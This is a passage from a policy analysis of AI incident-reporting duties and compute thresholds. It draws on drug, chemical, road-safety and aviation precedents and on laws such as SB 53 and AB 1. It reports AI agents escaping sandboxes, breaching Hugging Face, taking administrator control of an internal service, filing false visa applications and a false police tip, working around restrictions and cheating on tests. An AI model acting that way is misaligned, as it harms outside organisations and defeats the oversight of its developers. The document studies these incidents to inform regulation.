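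DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, shows how the duty can fail. By 1981 the company had evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It did not tell the EPA, which learned of the evidence about twenty years later, after a lawyer for people living near a DuPont plant obtained company documents. DuPont settled the EPA's claims in 2005 for $16.5 million, including a $10.25 million penalty, without admitting liability. Section 8(e) covered the evidence even though Congress did not know of the problem when it wrote the law. But the section let DuPont, which had the most to lose from reporting the risk, make the first judgement about it.

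Like DuPont, many other companies had withheld information. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to firms that searched their files and submitted whatever they should have reported. More than 100 companies took part and submitted over 10,000 overdue studies and reports. Many of these were probably of little importance, but a broad duty without active enforcement still seems to leave a lot of information unreported.

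### Mere involvement

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, removed that judgement in 2021. It ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the system had caused the crash. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day, later extended to five days, and minor crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

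This trigger suits new failures because the company does not have to diagnose them. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless cars, based partly on these reports, after several cars had hit gates, chains and other objects that a competent driver would have avoided. The collisions were minor and injured nobody. Waymo recalled the software on about 1,200 vehicles the following year. A rule limited to serious injuries would not have required reports of these collisions, and few people would have thought to include driving into chains in a list of failures.

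A company can still leave important facts out of a report. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but omitted the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

The larger difficulty for AI is that the order relies on a crash, which is rare and easy to recognise. People use frontier models for so many things that a duty to report every misfortune "involving" one would have almost no limit. The White House came close to imposing such a duty after Anthropic's disclosure. A task force created that month, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". But Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government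 would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be. The statement also did not define an incident.

A workable AI equivalent of the crash might be any action a developer's model takes on an outsider's computer system without permission from both the developer and the outsider. That would cover the breach and the visa applications without requiring anyone to decide whether a model had been deceptive. It would miss failures that stay inside the company, such as the takeover of OpenAI's internal service.

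### Near misses and limited immunity

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

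The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Anyone in aviation can tell NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about a situation they think was unsafe, whether or not it fits a category. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

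Reporters receive limited immunity in return. If a pilot files within 10 days of breaking a rule, the FAA may still find a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. FAA regulations also bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

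NASA has received more than two million reports. Many come from pilots who strayed from their assigned altitude and want the immunity that comes with reporting, so the volume partly reflects how much pilots want that immunity. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to determine how common a problem is. They are much more useful for learning that a problem exists and how it came about.

The system is voluntary, so it is not strictly a reporting duty, and it protects individuals. A direct copy for AI would give immunity to the on-call engineer who noticed the agents' message board in June. That engineer has no licence to lose but may well worry about an employer's reaction. A company mainly risks fines and lawsuits, so it would need different protections in exchange for reporting.

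### The four triggers applied

| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | Reportable if "serious" includes breaking into another company's systems. A filed account of the model would have to predict the breach specifically to make it expected. | Unexpected, but probably not serious. |
| Information suggesting substantial risk | Reportable, arguably from 5 July, when responders found that agents had administrator control of an internal service. | Weak for a single application. Stronger if Anthropic considers all the cases of "persistence" together. |
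| Mere involvement | Reportable if the trigger is unauthorised action on an outsider's system, but only once OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. | Reportable under the same definition. |
| Near miss | The earlier warnings were reportable, beginning around 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission. | Reportable. False applications reached a government system, and officials happened not to process them. |

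Only the substantial-risk and near-miss triggers could have produced a report before the agents reached Hugging Face, but they depend most on someone recognising that an odd event matters, which OpenAI's staff largely failed to do. The involvement trigger depends least on that recognition but takes effect later. A sensible law would probably combine them, with involvement as a minimum that a company cannot argue its way out of.

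A broad trigger will often catch incidents that look trivial, such as the visa applications. Twenty incomplete forms do not justify an emergency call to a regulator, but they deserve more attention alongside the false police tip and similar reports from other companies. A regulator therefore needs a way to find patterns among reports that are unremarkable on their own.

### Finding an unknown problem in a pile of reports

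Drug regulators use a simple statistic for this, the proportional reporting ratio. They take the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular effect and divide it by the same share for all other drugs. A ratio well above 1 suggests something unusual may be happening with that drug.

Suppose an AI regulator has received 1,700 reports, and some mention that an agent created a hidden copy of its own files:

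| | Mention the behaviour | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other systems | 15 | 1,485 | 1,500 |

The behaviour appears in 20 of the 200 reports on System A (10%) and 15 of the 1,500 on all other systems (1%), a ratio of 10. If the behaviour were spread evenly across all the reports, only about four of System A's would mention it. The numbers are small, but chance alone is a poor explanation, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to 19.

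Nobody has to suspect System A beforehand, because a computer can calculate the ratio for every combination of system and behaviour and show officials the highest ones. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried this on British side-effect reports for 15 new drugs. They flagged a combination if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a sufficiently strong result on a standard statistical test. Of the 481 resulting signals, about 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and the remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The method did not establish that any drug had caused the reported effects.

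The ratio also copes with one common form of under-reporting. If companies report only a tenth of all incidents, but do so evenly across systems and behaviours, the shares stay the same and so does the ratio. Uneven reporting distorts it badly, as a few changes to the example show:

- **Publicity.** A newspaper writes about System A's hidden copies, and users send in 30 more reports of them. The behaviour now appears in 50 of 230 reports, and the ratio rises to about 22, although System A behaves exactly as before.
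- **Padding.** System A's developer starts reporting every trivial fault and adds 800 reports that don't mention hidden copies. The share falls to 20 in 1,000 and the ratio to 2. The developer may simply be cautious, but the signal has nearly gone.
- **A shared fault.** Another system has the same problem, and its developer submits 100 reports of it. The share among the other systems rises to 115 in 1,600, and System A's ratio falls to about 1.4.

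The last of these may matter most for AI. Frontier developers use similar training methods, and agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have worked around restrictions to finish their tasks. A fault common to every frontier model would give each a ratio close to 1, and officials would notice it only by comparing this year's reports with last year's.

Incident counts can depend heavily on companies' reporting habits. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases drawn from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more cases in enough detail to include, so these counts don't measure how often each company's models misbehave. NHTSA had the same problem with its first ten months of data on driver-assistance systems, in which Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. Tesla had many such cars on the road,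 and they sent data to the company automatically, so it learned of crashes that other manufacturers never heard about.

The statistic also works only if someone recognises that different reports describe the same behaviour. Drug regulators use a standard medical vocabulary, but a new AI failure has no agreed name, so one company may report it as "unexpected tool use" and another as "sandbox communication". Free-text descriptions are therefore worth keeping alongside any categories on a form, so that officials can search old reports again once they know what to look for.

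AI developers could often provide an actual incident rate, which is better than a ratio of reports, because they can count their own test runs. Drug regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug without incident. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. A regulator given both numbers could watch whether the rate rose. Rates from different companies would still be hard to compare, because the tests differ and some companies search more thoroughly.

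### Proposals for a wider trigger

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest reporting information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that shows a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was harmed.

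This combines the drug trigger with the chemicals one. It would clearly have covered the breach, and probably the warnings before it. But "unexpected" needs a reference point, and the drug rule works because the company has already filed its expectations. Without that filing, a developer could claim afterwards that it had always thought an escape was possible. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to write the detailed rules, which could supply the reference point. The agency could also drop an event from the list once it was well understood, to keep the duty focused on new kinds of events.

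GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would remove the two assumptions that caused the most trouble in July, that a reportable incident has already caused harm and that it happens after release. The brief also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Without one in July, an involvement trigger could not have been applied to any developer until OpenAI made the connection itself.

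OpenAI has asked Congress for a narrower duty to give prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This duty is easier to apply than a test of deception or catastrophic risk, and it would have covered the June and July warnings. It might not have covered the police tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a public form, which its instructions had not forbidden.

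California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. According to her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act* (2026), it would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to "recent loss-of-control incidents from this past summer". Developers would have to report within 24 hours instead of the current 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

The summary describes the wider definition in terms of failures that have already happened. If the final text does the same, AB 1 will close last summer's gap but still rely on listing failures in advance. The visa applications are a good test case for legislators, because the model behind them did something its developer had not intended but did not obviously escape anyone's control.

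The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill and the state attorney general is a sponsor, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its text. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. A federal law could still block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, that would for three years override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models.

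### Too many reports

The most common objection to a broad trigger is that officials would receive more trivial reports than they could handle, and the audit of cancer-drug reports shows that this is a real danger. The problem could easily be worse for AI. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating. If each counted as a near miss and required its own form, a state emergency office would spend its time reading about cheating on tests.

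Different deadlines for different events would help. NHTSA wanted quick reports of serious crashes and monthly reports of minor ones. Arnold and Llerena propose that a company send a simple notice while it is still trying to contain an incident, and a full account later. Most events could go into periodic reports, where a developer might list each type of behaviour, how often it occurred and in how many runs, with one or two examples in full. The visa applications would fit well in such a report, since they would take up only a few lines and a reader could compare them with the next quarter's figures.

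Aggregation can hide important events, because a company has to decide which events to group together. A developer that classed its agents' message board under "unusual network traffic" would have hidden the most important fact in a total. Drug companies face the same problem, and FDA guidance recommends that they appoint a safety assessment committee and compare event rates across treatment groups. An AI company could report separately, and in full, any event its staff could not classify, since those events are the most important for a robust rule to catch.

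The case for accepting some excess reporting is stronger in AI than in medicine, because governments have little experience with failures of AI agents and do not yet know which small events precede large ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats producing evidence for future policy as a central purpose of SB 53 and lists the sorting of incident information among the choices California has to make now. A state that wants evidence should probably begin with a wide reporting trigger and narrow it as officials learn which reports they never use.

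### Fear of liability

A company may also hesitate to report its failures in writing to a government that could sue it. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company announced its part in the breach. The state had good reasons to investigate, but other companies' lawyers will notice that the lawsuit followed the announcement.

Under the drug rule, a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the event, and the company can still deny that it did. The government gives up almost nothing by offering this modest reassurance, and there is little reason to leave it out of an AI law. California keeps incident reports confidential, but confidentiality doesn't stop the state from acting on them.

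GovAI goes further and recommends trials of "safe harbours", rules that protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Their limits could follow those used in aviation. If OpenAI had reported the message board within 10 days of discovering it on 27 June, a safe harbour on the aviation model would have spared it a fine for that failure, provided the failure was inadvertent. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the aviation protection excludes accidents. Nor should a safe harbour cover a company that reports a fault and carries on regardless, since the next failure would no longer be inadvertent.

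Companies could abuse a safe harbour by reporting everything in vague terms to gain protection. The EPA's 1991 offer reduced penalties without removing them, and companies still submitted thousands of documents, which suggests that full immunity may be unnecessary. But companies that stayed out faced the prospect of much larger penalties, and a safe harbour has little value to a company that faces no real risk when it keeps quiet.

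Mandatory reporting also makes candour less of a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that volunteer attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If every developer has to report, a company no longer singles itself out by doing so.

### Less testing

The hardest objection to answer is that developers may look less carefully for failures, because a duty that begins when a company knows of a failure rewards it for not finding out. The summer's disclosures depended heavily on companies that chose to look. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. They would probably not have learned of it if Anthropic had not reviewed its old test records.

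Shorter reporting deadlines do little when a company is slow to discover a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The company took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to warn the police, so a 24-hour deadline that started on discovery would have saved about eight days.

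The drug rule deals with the problem by requiring companies to look for failures as well as report them. A company must promptly review all safety information it receives, from any source, including foreign studies and unpublished papers. An AI law could similarly require developers to search the records of their agents' actions at set intervals and whenever another developer reports a new kind of failure. Anthropic voluntarily searched its records in July after another developer reported such a failure, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other AI companies to do the same.

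Such searches are expensive. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet. A legal minimum would at least put every large developer under the same burden. Arnold and Llerena argue for minimum standards on similar grounds, because a company that must report only what its risk assessments uncover has a reason to do fewer assessments. GovAI also proposes that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. Otherwise, a company that learned of a new failure from a competitor might already have deleted the records it needed to check its own models for the same failure.

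## Compute thresholds and other ways to decide who is covered

A reporting duty, however broad, applies only to the companies and models that the law covers. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the EU sets it at 10^25. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. If he is right, the three state laws leave out some of the models that lawmakers most wanted to cover.

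### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to then adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

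Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Multiplying 6 by 2 × 10^11 and then by 1.5 × 10^13 gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's line and less than a fifth of the way to the American one. To reach 10^26 with the same text, the developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula then counts only the ones in use, so a model can be much bigger than its training compute suggests.)

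*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes a second method, which estimates training compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the example model would take about 52 days to train. Someone who knows how many chips a company rented, and for how long, can use this method to check the company's own figure.

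### Why lawmakers chose compute

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The commentary finds no strong technical basis for the figure.

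The case for measuring compute at all is better. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and outsiders can potentially check it. Erben and colleagues add that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and that large training runs are expensive, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Erben and colleagues know of no other measure that does as well on all these counts.

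Compute is useful for rules meant to withstand unforeseen failures because developers can estimate it in advance, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. SB 53 covers a developer that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so its duties can begin before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, similarly sees compute as a way to decide which models deserve scrutiny, not to predict exactly how capable they are. Even this modest use fails if the most capable models stay below the threshold.

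### Cheaper training

Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that amount falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and less than 10^25 about a month later. At this rate, lowering the American threshold to the European one would keep models of that ability covered for about two more years.

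The threefold rate is only an assumption, and progress may be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Some of this speedup could come from bigger training runs, so it doesn't show how fast compute needs are falling. If they were falling tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 would, after only one year, start to miss models as capable as those a threshold of 10^26 covers today.

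### Reasoning and longer thinking

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers have since added "reasoning training", which typically uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

The gains can be very large relative to the compute used. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed how it built o1. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek published more about its R1-Zero model, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

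SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so part of this gap should close as developers use more of it. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. But the law counts every operation equally, even if one used for reasoning training adds far more ability than one used for pretraining.

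Some of o1's improvement also came from thinking longer each time someone used it, and no law counts that as training compute. A developer could let a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations spend ten times as long on each question without getting any closer to the compute threshold. Tools can also improve a model without extra training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

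### Copying a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The same ratio may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger, but major developers do use the technique. Meta distilled the smaller models in its Llama 4 series from a much larger one called Behemoth.

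If the DistilBERT ratio held, a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could be used to train a student with 9 × 10^24. The student would fall below even the European threshold, although its teacher used three times the compute of the American one.

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". This covers a developer who keeps training the same model. A student model distilled from a teacher is a new model, however, so the most natural reading leaves out the teacher's compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments replaced that provision with California's wording. California's vetoed SB 1047 had tried to close a related gap. According to California State Assembly staff, it set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning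 a model that the bill already covered.

Distillation affects who should have duties as well as how to count compute. The student model's developer may be a small company that has never trained a large model, and the company that trained the teacher model may not know the student exists.

### What McCandlish disclosed

The disclosure came in a post on X, and some retellings changed its meaning. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) attributed it to an article that Anthropic's chief science officer published the same day, and took it to mean that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov replied by pointing to McCandlish's original post, which makes a narrower claim about most of the Claude models released in 2026, a group that presumably includes small, cheap ones. McCandlish explicitly included "ones that have pushed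 the frontier of capabilities" in the majority under the threshold, which rules out the possibility that every leading model was over it.

McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, as backslashN notes. SB 53 counts that training too, so a figure for pretraining alone would have left open whether the models exceeded the threshold during later training.

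McCandlish did not say which models used less than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's largest models, used more than that, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models used less. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, so even a careful outside estimate was probably more than three times too high.

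IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a longer account, in which McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Laboratories usually keep their training figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this one had a competitive downside. Outsiders can't check the figure, although lawmakers chose training compute as a measure partly because outsiders were supposed to be able to check it. The claim makes Anthropic's engineers look good, but it also supports stricter regulation of Anthropic, so the company has no obvious reason to invent it.

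### What SB 53 requires below the line

Anthropic very probably remains a "large frontier developer" under SB 53, since a single model above 10^26 operations is enough to meet the law's compute test. But most of the duties in the statute, which AGORA reproduces, attach to particular models. A large frontier developer therefore has quite different obligations for two models that it might offer side by side:

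| Duty under SB 53 | Model above 10^26 | Model at or below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover the model | Need not cover it |
| Public report when the model is released | Required | Not required |
| Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | "Encouraged, but not required" |
| Ban on false statements about the model's catastrophic risk | Applies | Does not apply |

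Which column applies depends on the amount of compute, not the model's ability. A company could have to publish a risk assessment for an old, inefficient model and have no obligations for a newer one that outperforms it. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models, so the law would probably change little about what it does at first. But the law would not stop Anthropic or a competitor from ending the practice for models below the threshold.

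A company whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, so it needs no framework, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are.

The distinction may also change the analysis of the Hugging Face breach, because the questions about deception and catastrophic risk matter only if one of the models involved was a frontier model. IT之家 reports that McCandlish argued the breach fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's models may have been below that threshold, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without their training figures. If the models were below it, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident even if the agents had killed someone.

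The legislature anticipated part of the problem, warning in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may come to pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. It did not anticipate that a large company's frontier model could fall below the compute threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026, according to IT之家, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

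Mowshowitz notes that AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December, would adopt the lower figure. SB 27, a more aggressive bill from State Senator Josh Becker, would do the same and would also limit how much computing power the biggest developers may devote to AI research.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that compliance would cost smaller firms and independent developers relatively more than large laboratories, which could use the rules to strengthen their position. The same article puts leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

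That comparison is a weaker argument against the proposed threshold after McCandlish's disclosure. The largest models may well have taken close to 10^27 operations to train, but if other frontier models took less than 10^26, they exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten. A threshold based on the largest training run would miss those models.

The point about cost depends on who would have to comply. At an illustrative $2 per hour for the chips described above, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, though a hobbyist could not, and the price will fall. If a law imposed audits on everyone above 10^25, Sacks would have a strong case. But Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, and SB 53 already exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its most demanding duties. Mowshowitz expects the meaningful restrictions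 in both California bills to affect only the leading laboratories.

The lower threshold would cover many more models as well as more companies. More than 30 publicly announced models had passed 10^25 by the middle of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI, as cited by the Center for Data Innovation, projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. All of these numbers are well above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should select.

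The forecasts are hard to check because there is no complete public count for late 2026, and any count relies on outside estimates for companies that keep their figures secret. Nesov's overestimate for the Opus models suggests that fewer models may be above 10^26 than outside estimates indicate. If so, the current threshold may cover fewer models than forecasters expected while also missing some of the strongest. In the long run, it could cover hundreds of ordinary models and still miss an unusually efficient one.

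### What other tests would miss

**Company spending.** Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the largest AI developers as companies. They suggest covering companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company tests, secures and uses its models, which can't be judged from the properties of any single model.

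The Hugging Face breach fits this argument because the failures lay largely in how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents. A spending test would cover OpenAI regardless of how it had trained the models involved. More efficient training is also less likely to bring a company below a spending threshold than below a compute threshold, because a company that learns to train models more cheaply will probably spend the savings on training more of them.

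A spending test would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's. It also needs a definition of research spending, and large companies are good at shifting costs to get around such definitions. The test determines only which companies have duties, so lawmakers must still specify which models those duties cover. California could fix much of its current problem by requiring large frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

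The state may be moving in that direction. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Universal standards leave no gap between categories, but Sacks's concern about small firms applies again unless the baseline is light.

A law could set its threshold relative to the largest model, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a far steadier number than a fixed threshold would produce.

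A relative threshold can stop covering a dangerous model when somebody trains a bigger one. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon. It is covered while the largest model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, but not once a competitor reaches 10^27, although it is just as dangerous as before. A relative threshold suits duties meant for developers at the frontier, but is a poor fit for hazards that do not depend on a model's rank. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest training runs, which McCandlish says Anthropic does not.

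**Capability tests.** The most direct approach is to measure what models can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct a federal testing centre to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This would catch efficient and distilled models. But officials can only test for abilities they have thought of, so the tests are weak protection against unforeseen failures. Results also depend on the tools and thinking time that testers allow.

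Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties because it is a general measure of how well a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on their progress. Unlike training compute, loss reflects better algorithms. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it ignores reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 model had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) reports general capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Lorica adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning.

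**Official designation.** Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the 10^25 compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark performance, how autonomous it is, what tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes a large impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model.

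Designation is the only one of these tests that doesn't require lawmakers to set a number in advance. An official who sees a small model doing something alarming can act on it. But someone has to notice first, and the developer will often know much more than the Commission. The criteria about users also don't help with a model a company keeps for its own research.

Three hypothetical models show where the tests give different results. The first is an efficient frontier model that a rich laboratory trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. The second is a distilled model that a start-up trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The third is a research model that a rich laboratory trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and uses only internally.

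| Test | Efficient frontier model | Start-up's distilled model | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No | No | No |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | No | Yes |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run, if that is 10^27 | No | No | No |
| Capability test | Yes, if it measures the right ability | Yes, if it measures the right ability | Only if the law requires tests before release |
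| Official designation | Yes, once officials act | Yes, if officials notice | Unlikely, because officials may not know of it |

### "And" and "or"

Legislators usually combine several tests because each one misses something. The effect depends on whether the rules cover developers who meet any one test or only those who meet all of them.

Suppose a law uses two tests, one for compute and one for spending, and each misses 20% of the developers who ought to have duties. If a developer must meet both, the law covers 64% of them (80% of 80%) and misses 36%. If meeting either is enough, it misses only 4% (20% of 20%). If each test also wrongly includes 10% of harmless developers, requiring both includes 1% of them and requiring either includes 19%. These figures assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. In practice compute and spending tend to rise together, so the differences would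 be smaller, but requiring both would still miss more developers who ought to have duties and include fewer harmless ones.

California has generally joined its conditions with "and". SB 1047 applied to models that passed a compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. Such a cost condition weakens as chips become cheaper. At the $2 rate above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so if the rate fell by a third, the run would cost less than $100 million.

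SB 53 began with a compute test for large developers. California State Assembly staff explain that a committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The revenue test protects small firms, but it also lets a young company with billions in investment and few sales train the world's most powerful model without publishing a safety framework. The company would still have to provide a basic report on the model and report critical incidents.

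SB 27 also requires two conditions to be met together. Its strictest limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they worry about the compute condition. By their reading, the $1 billion includes only research on models above 10^25, so a laboratory could spend far more than that on smaller models and meet neither condition. A spending test should make up for the weaknesses of a compute test, but on this reading both would fail if training took less compute.

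The bill's limits also don't apply to individual models below 10^25, even when the developer is covered. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model under this threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models the bill would let companies use for research. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

Replacing "and" with "or" between a rule's conditions only works if each condition makes sense by itself. If SB 53 covered any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations *or* had more than $500 million in revenue, it would cover large supermarket chains. Spending on AI research would work much better than revenue, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on it is worth watching whatever the size of its models.

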